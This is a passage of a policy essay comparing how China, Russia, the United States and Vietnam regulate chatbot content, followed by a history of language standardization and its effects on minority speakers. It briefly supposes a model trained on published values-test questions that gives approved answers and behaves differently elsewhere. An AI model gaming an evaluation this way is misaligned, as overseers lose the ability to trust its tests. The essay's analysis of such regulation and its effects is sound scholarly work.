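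The entry on undermining national unity and social stability creates the difficulty, because neither document defines these terms. The company has to write its own procedure for recognizing each risk. The regulator can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service if the model drafts the complaint and an official objects. A refusal carries no penalty unless a similar question is in the must-answer bank, which the company wrote itself. The company can meet the bank's minimum on ethnicity with 20 questions about festivals and food. So although the text supports answering, a cautious company would probably class the complaint as a threat to unity, and China's 2026 law on ethnic unity may make that more likely.

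A less political clause could also affect her. It requires providers to make answers conform more closely to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". This is sensible for a question about vaccines. But a minority's experience of whether children learn better in their first language may differ from the mainstream perception, and the clause favors the mainstream perception.

### A worked example: 60 flagged pages in 1,000

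The 5 percent limit is the same for every language, but it can exclude a much larger share of the data in a small language than in a large one. In a hypothetical case, a company finds five usable websites in Tibetan and 10,000 in Mandarin, each with 20,000 pages. It samples 1,000 pages from one Tibetan site and flags 60, or 6 percent, so it has to leave out the whole site. If one Mandarin site fails in the same way, the company loses 20 percent of its Tibetan pages but only 0.01 percent of its Mandarin pages.

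| | Tibetan | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Pages before the check | 100,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Pages lost with one site | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of the language's text lost | 20% | 0.01% |

If the sample is representative, 18,800 of the 20,000 lost Tibetan pages contained nothing objectionable. Removing only the flagged pages would have taken out 1,200 pages, or 1.2 percent of the Tibetan text. When the company flags 50 pages in 1,000 on a site, it only has to remove those pages, because 5 percent does not exceed the limit. If it flags 51, it has to remove the whole site.

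A site under the limit can also fail by chance, and the standard sets no sample size for this check. If 4.5 percent of a site's pages are banned, a sample of 1,000 will still exceed the limit about one time in five, and a sample of 100 about three times in ten. Screening errors can also push a site over the limit. The company may use keywords or a classifier in place of human readers, and a classifier trained on little Tibetan might wrongly flag harmless pages. If 30 of the 60 flagged pages were errors, the true share would be 3 percent, but the site would still be excluded.

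The standard also requires several sources for each language. This ought to encourage companies to look for more Tibetan text, but if a language has only two usable sites and one fails, a company can't comply by training on the other alone. It has to find another source, possibly abroad, or drop the language. The standard allows foreign text, including text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, in "reasonable" combination with domestic text.

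A company that wants the Tibetan pages can get around the limit because a "source" can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. Suppose the rejected site makes up a tenth of a dataset in which only 1 percent of the other pages are banned. Only 1.5 percent of the whole dataset is then banned, so it passes, and the company filters out the flagged pages one by one. Companies don't have to publish which sources they reject, so outsiders can't tell how often they reject such sites or keep them as part of a larger dataset.

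### Users who keep asking

Providers must also screen what users type. Under TC260-003, after a user entered three banned inputs in a row or five in one day, the provider was to take measures such as suspending the user's service. Under the 2025 standard, each provider sets and announces its own limits. These could be stricter or more lenient, but users can at least find them out in advance.

The mother's rewording could look like persistence. If the filter classes her complaint as a threat to unity and refuses it, she might soften it twice and reach the old threshold on her third attempt. She has another reason to be cautious, because the Interim Measures require providers to keep the records and report to the authorities when they find someone using their service for illegal activities. A peaceful complaint to a school is not an illegal activity, but she can't see how the filter has classed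 it.

A model that runs on her own phone would still be screened. Such models need a security module that checks their answers against keywords, keeps logs, and can upload or export those logs. In July 2026 the regulator announced that seven services of this kind, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed their filing, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

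### Testing before release

Before a company can put a model on the market, officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, test it in addition to the company's own tests. *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reproduces a July 2024 *Financial Times* report that the regulator had required ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review. Officials asked each model large batches of questions, many of them on sensitive subjects. Davies (2024), in *Communist AI?*, adds that some of the questions were about Xi Jinping.

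Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedure from interviews with Chinese lawyers who guided companies through it in 2024. The company gives provincial officials test accounts before release. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, though it can get stuck in this loop for a long time. Scholars disagree about whether this is licensing or mere registration. The interviews support calling it licensing for public chatbots, since officials can hold a model back until they are satisfied. However, the lawyers said that the procedure kept changing, and their accounts sometimes conflicted.

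In practice, companies seem to face stricter demands than those in the standard. *The Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024), reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of these concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The standard requires only 2,000 and 500, respectively. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, gives lower figures than the newspaper but also advises clients to exceed the standard, with at least 5,000 test questions and a refusal rate of 97 percent. The newspaper relied on unnamed people and NetEase profits from demanding rules, but both accounts indicate that a company that only just meets the published thresholds may not be approved.

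By June 30, 2026, the regulator had accepted filings for 988 generative AI services, according to the consultancy AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. The process burdens small developers most. A reporter who posed as a student founder for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with the paperwork. A review typically takes two to five months. A small team building a Tibetan chatbot could avoid the full filing by using an approved model unchanged, which requires only a simpler registration, but it would have to accept that model's refusals and the quality of its Tibetan. Retraining the model to improve its Tibetan would require the full filing.

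### How strictly officials enforce it

In the introduction to its translation, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The doubt is strongest for training data. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing the source of data are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use banned data and hide it. Some officials also have reasons to hold back on regulation. According to Woo, people familiar with the government's thinking said it feared that too much regulation would leave China behind the United States.

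Officials can enforce the rules on answers more easily than the rules on training data, because they can see a model's answers through a test account but can't see what it was trained on. The mother's complaint is therefore probably at greater risk than the Tibetan website, at least as long as companies can conceal their sources.

That may be changing. In April 2026 the regulator began a four-month campaign whose targets included unregistered models, unsafe training datasets, disinformation and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that by July the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source datasets. Many developers can draw on a single open dataset, so removing one may affect more models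 than rejecting a website does.

A separate standard contains more detailed rules for training data. China finalized it in April 2025, but CSET (2025) had still not found a public copy of the full text that December. CSET notes that the standards body now often delays publication for months. During that time, the editor of a Tibetan website could read the earlier draft but could not check which of its rules were in the final version.

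## Rules in Russia, the United States and Vietnam

China requires chatbots offered to the public to follow its content rules. Russia applies its rules mainly to developers that choose to hold an official status, and the United States applies its rules mainly to developers that choose to take federal contracts. Vietnam has a general AI law but leaves most political limits to its existing speech laws.

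### Whom the Russian law binds

Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on July 26, 2026, and its main provisions took effect on September 1. The law covers "large foundation models", which it defines as general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists YandexGPT and the state-controlled bank Sber's GigaChat as Russian examples, and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as foreign ones.

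The AI law passed by Russia's State Duma lists "consideration and respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" among its principles for regulating AI, in Meduza's translation (*Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*, 2026). Human rights and respect for free will are also on the list. These principles apply to the whole field, so they can guide any later rule, but they do not require every model to be tested.

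The test applies to models that developers want to count as "sovereign" or "national". A Russian company must carry out every stage of a sovereign model's development and be able to reproduce the whole process. A national model may include foreign parts if they carry an open-source license. In both cases, Russian owners must control the developer, and the model must process requests in Russian-owned data centers inside the country. Both kinds of model also need confirmation that they comply with Russian law and traditional values. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the law's specific duties on security, operating rules and documentation apply only to developers of these two kinds of model.

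Other models remain legal, including foreign ones. The digital ministry's first draft, published in March 2026, would have regulated the whole AI market and banned cross-border AI services. Companies and legal experts criticized it, and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the ban had gone by the time parliament voted. The clause on values stayed. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, note that the final text still covers models made available to users in Russia, so foreign developers may fall within its scope. But SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) found no specific penalties yet for breaking the law. For now, a developer that fails or skips the values test loses only the status.

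The status can bring state support, though, and it lets a developer train on openly available copyrighted works without asking the owners. From March 1, 2027, the government may also name uses for which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The explanatory note to the law mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could be longer. Systems that already use another model on that date can keep it until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

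Russian developers are also poorly placed to refuse the offer. Kuteynikov and Popovets observe that four leading ones, Sber, Yandex, T-Bank and the telecom company MTS, all depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill. The Russian radio station Business FM reported in August 2026 that the values check would be voluntary, but that passing it would give access to public procurement. Companies that need the government's goodwill may therefore feel pressure to take the check.

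### The draft values test

Officials had not finished the rules for the test by the end of November. On October 9 the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* quoted a presidential official as saying that ministries were still drafting them. On November 27 the digital ministry opened a package of draft rules for public comment, according to the technology news site CNews. Three days later TV Rain, an independent Russian channel, described the draft on values, which would take effect on March 1, 2027.

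Under that draft, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would test the models with federal funding. A developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, prove that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model. The institute would send the model test questions and compare its replies with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as graders.

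An earlier plan involved the security services. Kuteynikov and Popovets cite an August report in the newspaper *Vedomosti* that the ministry was writing the rules with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the agency for technical security and export control. Accredited laboratories would have tried to bypass each model's safeguards, and the ministry would have made the final decision. The ministry also planned to work with industry to turn the official list of values into a benchmark, a fixed set of scored test questions.

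The laboratory would update and publish the questions no more than once a year. Outsiders could then see them, which they rarely can in China, where companies write their own test questions. If the published set contained a question about schooling in Tatar, a regional language with several million speakers, Tatar parents could read it and object. But developers could also train their models on the published questions. A model might then pass by giving the approved answers and behave differently on everything else.

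AI graders create another difficulty because they can interpret the same values differently. Suppose a Tatar-speaking mother asks a model for a petition for more lessons in Tatar. One grader could score a helpful reply as respect for the heritage of Russia's peoples, and another could score it as a threat to their unity. The official list of values supports both readings, so the score largely depends on the reference answers and on who trained the grader. Neither the principle in the law nor the list of values determines those.

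A "national" model tested for national values can be built on a foreign one. YandexGPT 5 Pro and models from T-Bank and MTS started from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained under Chinese rules. Their developers would be fitting Russian values onto that model.

### What "traditional values" already means in Russia

The phrase's legal source is Decree No. 809, which Putin signed on November 9, 2022. Its list of traditional values includes human rights, mercy and justice as well as patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family and the unity of Russia's peoples. Few people would object to most of it. As with China's core socialist values, the trouble comes from the more political entries and how officials use them.

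The decree treats the promotion of "non-traditional sexual relations" as part of a destructive ideology that threatens the family. In December 2022 Russia extended its ban on such "propaganda" from material aimed at children to material for any audience. In 2023 it banned medical and legal gender transition, with a narrow medical exception. Taking part in an extremist organization is a crime in Russia, and in November 2023 the Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, although no organization of that name existed.

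The decree is gentler toward established religious minorities. It credits Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Judaism with shaping the country's values and gives Orthodox Christianity a special role. Smaller groups have less protection. The Supreme Court banned the Jehovah's Witnesses' organizations as extremist in 2017, five years before the decree, and courts have since imprisoned members for practicing their faith. That ban rests on the law against extremism, so a model could in principle describe the group neutrally and still pass a test on values, but a cautious developer might not take the risk.

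These laws also matter for models that are not examined. Kuteynikov and Popovets point out that content rules bound Russian developers before the AI law existed. So a company that never applies for either status avoids the examination but still has a reason to make its chatbot careful when a teenager asks whether it is normal to be gay. The examination adds a reward for going further and gives officials a way to check.

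The government justifies these rules by arguing that models carry values whether or not anyone intends them to. In November 2026 Putin argued that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to its users, and that Russia should therefore control the behavior of its own models, TV Rain reported. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the law would give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Gabriel would accept Putin's premise, but it doesn't follow that the Kremlin should choose the values for 140 million people who disagree with one another.

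Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, thinks the motive for the policy is security more than culture. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), she traces it to the 2011 mass protests in Moscow against election fraud. In her account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of destabilizing the state, and in 2014 Russia's military doctrine listed attempts to undermine "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a threat. She was writing about the March draft, which included restrictions on foreign systems, and she leaves open how far these measures were coordinated. If she is right, protest organizers have the most to fear from the values test, even if they are Orthodox, heterosexual and ethnically Russian.

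Some Russian officials want the law to go further. According to the Tatarstan news agency Tatar-inform, Alexander Zhuravsky, a deputy head of department in the presidential administration, said in early November that Russia needed a sovereign AI in line with its traditional values and that the law should require this.

### Purchasing rules in the United States

The American government has no general power to license chatbots, and the First Amendment would make such a power hard to create. But the government buys a great deal of software, and on July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy.

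The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

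The order is not neutral on diversity programs. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and "an existential threat to reliable AI", and it names no dogma from any other part of the political spectrum. It describes DEI in AI as including discrimination by race or sex, which is already illegal in many settings, but also the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

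This makes the second principle hard to apply to transgender people. Suppose a veteran asks a government chatbot how to change the sex recorded on a medical file. A neutral tool would explain the current rules. But if the order classes the idea of being transgender as ideology, a vendor could worry about even ordinary wording, such as using the pronouns the veteran asked for. The order cites as an example of bias a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A developer could correct that absurd answer without changing the answer to the veteran, but a nervous vendor may change both.

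The government can point to Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced images of racially diverse Vikings and American founders when users asked for historical pictures. Google paused the feature and apologized. The order argues that a government has a duty not to buy a product that sacrifices accuracy in this way. It also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, which sets it apart from the Chinese measures.

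In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued instructions for carrying out the order in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must put the two principles into contracts for language models, collect basic documents from the vendor, such as its rules on acceptable use and a description of the model, and provide a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Compliance therefore consists largely of paperwork. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing, for example, their hidden instructions or test results, and it directs officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where they can.

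If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The agency can't fine the vendor for what its public chatbot writes.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the order censorship in 2025. It accepted that the First Amendment lets a government choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argued that a government may not use its purchasing power to shape the information available to everyone else. EFF expected that companies would change their models to win lucrative contracts and that these changes would reach the public. It also feared that developers would stop working to reduce racial and gender bias, which would make the models less accurate.

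The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, in a case about groups that received federal money to fight HIV abroad. Congress could decide what the money was for, but it could not make the groups adopt the government's view on prostitution as their own. By that reasoning, an agency may specify how its own chatbot answers, but it would be much harder to defend requiring the vendor to change its consumer product as well. The order does not explicitly require this, so EFF's objection depends on what companies do under pressure, and a court would want evidence of that.

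In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a proposal on undisclosed steering, which means tilting a model's answers without telling its users. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive practices across most of the economy, so a rule from it could cover models that no agency buys. The proposal isn't binding unless the commission adopts it. Requiring disclosure is less restrictive than requiring approved views, and it could help users understand why a model deflects their questions. But the word "steering" implies a neutral course, and no model follows one. If officials may decide which training choices count as steering, they could investigate a company for training its model to use a transgender person's pronouns while ignoring a company that trained its model not to.

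### Vietnam's general AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on March 1, 2026. The law looks more like the European Union's approach than China's. Providers classify their systems as high, medium or low risk, and their duties increase with the risk. The law applies to both foreign and Vietnamese companies.

Most of the law's bans on uses of AI would be unremarkable elsewhere. It forbids using AI to deceive people in ways that cause serious harm, or to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups. The law counts ethnic minorities among these groups, along with children and older people. It also forbids forged content that could seriously endanger national security or public order.

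Dissenters have more to fear from a broader clause, which bans using AI for anything that other laws prohibit. Article 117 of Vietnam's criminal code punishes making or spreading material against the state with up to 20 years in prison, and courts have used it against bloggers and journalists. A chatbot that helps someone write an essay in favor of free elections might therefore be helping with a crime. Because the clause relies on other laws, the AI law doesn't need its own list of banned political topics. Lawyers will probably advise providers to be cautious about what their models write about the Communist Party of Vietnam.

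### The four systems side by side

| | China | Russia | United States | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the content rules | chatbots and other generative services offered to the public | values test only for sovereign and national models; general speech law for all | language models that federal agencies buy | AI systems in general, with duties that depend on risk |
| Penalty | delayed launch, ordered corrections, suspension | no status; no specific penalties in the AI law so far | lost contract and removal costs | sanctions under the AI law and other laws, including criminal law |
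| Appeal | general administrative review for companies; users can complain to the provider or regulator | general court review of official decisions | time to fix the problem, then contract-dispute procedures | general administrative complaints and courts |
| Freedom to use another model | limited to approved services for the public | yes, except where the government reserves a use | yes, outside the agency's own systems | yes, if the provider follows the law |

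The ways to appeal mostly serve companies. A mother who gets no help from an AI model with a school petition can complain in China, and she could use the feedback channel at an American agency, but neither option requires anyone to give her a draft.

A developer loses less by refusing a government's purchasing condition than by refusing the terms of a license to operate. A hypothetical company might earn $2 billion a year from the public and $100 million from the government. If it rejects a purchasing condition, it loses the $100 million but can still sell the same model to everyone else. Rejecting the terms of a license would lose it all $2.1 billion, and the public would lose access to the model.

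The company's third choice is to accept the condition. Whether it then changes the public model too depends on which would cost more, maintaining a separate government version or losing customers over the change. Suppose a separate version costs $30 million a year to maintain. If changing the model for everyone would lose $10 million in sales, the company does better by making the change. If it would lose $50 million, the company does better with two versions. So a purchasing condition is most likely to spread to the public model when ordinary customers hardly notice the change, and few of them will notice a change that affects only a small minority.

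Cheaper customization weakens this effect. OpenAI's plans for the Emirates suggest that a developer can adapt a model for one government without rebuilding it. An American company can probably afford to give an agency its own settings and leave the public model unchanged, so the outcome EFF fears seems avoidable, though companies may not avoid it.

Russia could widen the effect of its values test without changing the test itself. If the government requires approved models only in its own information systems, the test will work much like an American purchasing condition. If it also requires them in schools, hospitals and banks, a developer without approval will have few large customers left, and a Tatar-speaking mother who wants a different model will be able to use one only at home.

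## What past language standardization did to minority speakers

States chose a language for their citizens long before anyone could choose values for a chatbot, so researchers can follow the results over generations. They can test whether common norms make a people more united, and get some idea of what speakers of other languages lost.

### How one variety becomes the norm

A standard language usually begins as the speech of one region or class. A government makes it the norm by using it in courts and tax offices, teaching it in schools and requiring it in exams for public jobs. Printers then adopt it because it has more readers. Each step gives people a reason to take the next one. For example, a farmer who can't fill in a form in the standard language will want his children to learn it.

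The American political scientist James C. Scott explained in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that a single official language makes a village "legible" to officials, who would otherwise depend on local go-betweens to follow its contracts, wills and quarrels. Scott thought it might be the most powerful simplification that states impose, since so many others depend on it. It also shifts the burden of translation from the tax collector to the villager, who now needs an interpreter to deal with the state.

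Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, was more interested in why speakers accept standardization. In *Language and Symbolic Power* (1991), he treated ways of speaking as goods whose value is set by a market. Two people may put the same point equally well, but the one who uses the official variety gets the job or the judge's attention. Parents notice this and stop speaking the less valued language to their children, without any law telling them to. In an example from Bourdieu's native Béarn, in southwestern France, the mayor of Pau addressed an audience in good Béarnais, and the local newspaper reported that people were moved. A farmer who spoke Béarnais every day would not have been praised for it. People admired the mayor because they knew he could have spoken French.

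If Bourdieu is right, a ban on a language should do less to end it than a job market that rewards another one.

### France from Grégoire to the Third Republic

In 1790 Henri Grégoire, a Catholic priest in the revolutionary assembly, sent out a questionnaire about local speech. His report of June 1794 called for the destruction of the "patois", a dismissive word for every language in France except French. He estimated that at least 6 million of roughly 28 million people knew no French, that as many again could not keep up a conversation in it, and that no more than 3 million spoke it purely. *Schools, Language, and Nations* (Blanc and Kubo, 2021) states that only ten percent of the population spoke French at the time of the Revolution, which fits the last of these figures. But Grégoire's numbers, all of them guesses, also imply that about 16 million people could hold a conversation in some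 form of French.

Grégoire had also campaigned for the civil rights of Jews and against slavery, and he saw a common language as a matter of equality because citizens who couldn't read the laws would have to leave government to the educated few. His colleague Bertrand Barère was more suspicious, and in a speech that January he associated Breton with superstition and German with hatred of the Republic. This made people suspected dissenters because of the language they spoke at home.

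According to Lespoux (2021), Barère already wanted schools to spread French, but they only began to do so effectively under a series of laws passed between 1833 and the early 1880s. Lespoux stresses that French policy aimed to make the regional languages disappear, not to add a common language alongside them. The historian Eugen Weber reported in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that an official survey in 1863 still found no French spoken in 8,381 of 37,510 communes, which held about a quarter of the population.

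France's Third Republic made primary school free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882. In parts of Brittany and the south, a teacher would hand an object such as a wooden clog to a child caught speaking the local language. The child could pass it on by catching someone else, and the teacher punished whoever held it at the end of the day. Textbooks treated local languages more gently. *Rewriting the Nation* (Maillard, 2019) begins with the most famous of these textbooks, an 1877 story by Augustine Fouillée about two boys who travel around France. At one inn the boys can't understand the people around them, and the older brother explains that not everyone there has been able to go to school.

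Railways, newspapers and military service spread French in the same decades, so the schools may have had less effect than their founders believed. To isolate the effect of schooling, Blanc and Kubo used a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just above and just below an official cut-off. If a law required a school only in villages of more than 500 people, for example, a village of 510 would be much like one of 490 except for the school, so a later difference in language would probably come from the school. They digitized a survey of the languages spoken in each municipality at the end of the nineteenth century and found that state schooling did cause people to adopt French. In *French*, a later version of the study, they report that local elites and people's own demand for education were instrumental in this. That supports Bourdieu, since schools had the most effect where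 families wanted what they offered.

Families had good reasons to want their children to learn French. It opened up jobs in the post office, on the railways and in Paris, and it let conscripts write home. Bet On It's *The Mixed Messages of French Schooling*, an economist's account of reading Weber, describes the overall impression as one of nationalism and progress advancing together.

Brittany still had about a million Breton speakers around 1950, almost seventy years after school became compulsory, but a 2024 survey found only about 107,000. Schools had made the children bilingual, and Breton collapsed when those children grew up and raised their own children in French.

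Spain's government also wanted one language but paid for far fewer schools than France's. In the 1880s, about 75 percent of French children were enrolled in primary school, compared with 42 percent of Spanish children, according to Caminal, Di Paolo and Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2025) in *Bilingual Education and Identity*. They think this difference in schooling is probably why Catalan, Basque and Galician are in better health today than the regional languages of France.

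### Bans on German in American schools

French schools spread a language, but the argument from cohesion also depends on people coming to feel they belong. The best evidence on this comes from the United States, where many schools taught partly in German until the country entered the First World War. Between 1917 and 1923, 23 states restricted teaching in foreign languages. Ohio and Indiana specifically targeted German.

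*Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) examines what became of the pupils by comparing children of German immigrants in Ohio and Indiana with those in neighboring Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such laws. It also compares children who were at school during the ban with people who had already left. Suppose marriage between German-Americans rose by 8 percentage points from the older group to the younger one in the states with a ban, and by 1 point in the others. The method would subtract the 1 point, because wartime hostility affected German-Americans in both groups of states, and attribute the remaining 7 points to the ban.

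The actual effects were about that size. In the working-paper version, Fouka (2016) estimated that affected children of German immigrants were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry within their ethnic group and 7 to 9 points less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War. They also gave their own children more German-sounding names, a difference equivalent to choosing Adelbert over Ted.

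Parents seem to explain much of this. The effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, when only one parent was German. It was stronger in counties with few Germans, where parents couldn't rely on neighbors to pass on the culture, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose church had long run German-language schools. A later overview by Fouka (2023) uses figures on schools and Sunday schools from 1916 to 1921 to add direct evidence that families made up for the lost German lessons.

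However, the German language did not recover. The Supreme Court struck down such bans in private schools in 1923, but most church schools never went back to teaching in German. A government that judged the policy by the number of German classes would have called it a success, even though it strengthened German identity.

The study can't show whether children reacted to losing their lessons or to the insult of a law against their parents' language. The ban also coincided with arrests and mob violence, so a ban passed in calmer times might have caused less resentment.

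Such laws also did little to improve immigrant children's English. Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer studied English-only school laws across the country. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, they found that on average the laws made immigrant children no more likely to speak English fluently, read it or stay in school, because most were learning English quickly anyway. English literacy did improve among children in city centers and children whose parents were illiterate or not fluent. A state could have given these children English lessons without forbidding German to everyone.

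Caminal and colleagues mention a similar result from Prussia, which used its schools to try to turn Poles into Germans. More central spending on education between 1886 and 1911 raised support for nationalist parties overall, but it strengthened Polish identity among the Polish minority.

### The disputed case of Catalonia

Catalonia is often cited as proof that schools can create a national identity. Franco's dictatorship allowed only Spanish in the classroom. In 1983 the new regional government began to make Catalan the main language of teaching, so that every pupil would leave school fluent in both languages. In *Education, Language and Identity* (2013), Irma Clots-Figueras and Paolo Masella found that people who spent more years in these schools felt more Catalan and were more likely to vote for parties that wanted more regional power.

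An earlier study, *Compulsory Language Educational Policies and Identity Formation* (Aspachs-Bracons, Clots-Figueras and colleagues, 2008), had a similar result. It found that Catalonia's compulsory language reform in schools affected identity, while the Basque Country's reform, which let parents choose the language of their child's schooling, did not.

A serious weakness of the 2013 study is that it used a single survey from 2001. In one survey, everyone with more Catalan schooling is also younger, so the researchers had to assume how people's sense of identity changes with age. Caminal and colleagues used 18,081 responses from surveys between 2014 and 2020, in which people born in the same year answered at different ages. They found almost no overall effect. When they reanalyzed the 2001 survey with a simpler curve for the effect of age, the original result also disappeared.

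The small effect they did find went in the opposite direction. Ten years of the new schooling lowered the share of people who felt "only Catalan" by about 5 points, from 38 percent. The share didn't change among native Catalan speakers, but it fell by 9 points, from 15 percent, among native Spanish speakers, even though their Catalan improved. This happened under a reform that no member of the regional parliament voted against, and to people whose own language dominates the rest of Spain.

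The newer study has better data, and it somewhat weakens the argument from cohesion. Schools can teach almost anyone a language, but they can't instill loyalty as reliably, and compulsory schooling has sometimes reduced it among people who speak a different language at home.

### Sri Lanka's Sinhala and Indonesia's Malay

When Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became independent in 1948, its government still worked in English, which fewer than one person in ten could speak. The Sinhalese majority had a fair complaint about this, and in 1956 parliament made Sinhala the only official language. But about a quarter of the population spoke Tamil. Many Tamils had made careers in the civil service by doing well in English exams, and now they had to qualify in Sinhala. The political scientist Neil DeVotta reports in *Blowback* (2004) that Tamils held 30 percent of posts in the administrative service in 1956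 and 5 percent in 1970.

Tamil leaders first protested peacefully. In 1957 the prime minister agreed to let officials use Tamil in the north and east, but he abandoned the agreement the next year under pressure from Buddhist monks and Sinhalese politicians. A civil war began in 1983 and lasted until 2009. Tamil became an official language only in 1987. The language law was one cause of the war, along with other grievances such as university admissions and anti-Tamil riots. It convinced many Tamils that peaceful politics would not protect them.

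Indonesian nationalists chose differently in 1928. Although nearly half the population spoke Javanese, they adopted a form of Malay, a trading language that few people spoke as their mother tongue. Almost everyone had to learn it, so no large group had an advantage in exams and offices. Tanzania did something similar with Swahili, which had few native speakers away from the coast. Caminal and colleagues cite research on Indonesia in the 1980s that fits this explanation. It found that people took up the national language more readily in places with many small groups than in places with a few large, opposing ones.

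Some evidence suggests that such a policy also helps people cooperate. In *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), the economist Edward Miguel compared neighboring districts of Kenya and Tanzania. Ethnically mixed communities in the Kenyan district raised less money for their schools than uniform ones did, but in the Tanzanian district mixing made little difference. But Miguel credits Tanzania's whole nation-building program, of which Swahili was only one part, and he studied only two districts.

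Neither country spared its minorities entirely. Indonesia closed Chinese-language schools in the 1960s, and Tanzania keeps more than a hundred smaller languages out of its classrooms. The solution also isn't open to every state. In China, minorities make up 8.89 percent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026). The common language there belongs to the majority, although many Han Chinese also grew up speaking something quite different from Mandarin.

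### China's 2026 law on ethnic unity

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress took effect on July 1, 2026. The legislature had passed it in March by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions, according to Dang (2026) in *China*. Minority delegates hold 442 seats, nearly 15 percent, which is more than their share of the population, but at most three of them voted against the law.

Wei (2026), in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, compares the final Chinese text with two earlier drafts. The rule that schools must teach in Mandarin was not in the first draft, from September 2025, but appeared in the second that December.

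| Article | Who it concerns | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | schools | Mandarin as the basic language of teaching |
| 15 | offices, companies and associations | Mandarin in the more prominent position where public signs need two languages |
| 15 | the state | respect for learning and using minority languages; support for standardizing and digitizing them |
| 20 | parents | a duty to teach children to love the Communist Party and the Chinese nation; no instilling of ideas harmful to ethnic unity |
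| 31 and 61 | internet operators | a duty to stop, delete, record and report user posts that undermine ethnic unity; penalties for failing to |
| 59 | employers and businesses | penalties for refusing work, goods or services because of ethnicity |
| 63 | people and groups abroad | legal liability for undermining ethnic unity in China |

Officials deny that the law sets the languages against each other. In China Daily's *China reaffirms support for both standard Chinese and ethnic languages* (2026), Lei Jianbin, a senior legislative official, notes that more than 100 countries name a common, official or national language in their constitutions. Xinhua's *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026) quotes a Tibetan graduate who could talk easily with the technical team at a job interview because she spoke standard Chinese, and who still uses Tibetan with colleagues and customers. That is a gain,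 and many Tibetan parents presumably want it for their children. Xinhua also quotes a school administrator in Lhasa whose pupils speak different Tibetan dialects and need a common language. That need is a weaker argument for Mandarin, because a standard form of Tibetan could also meet it.

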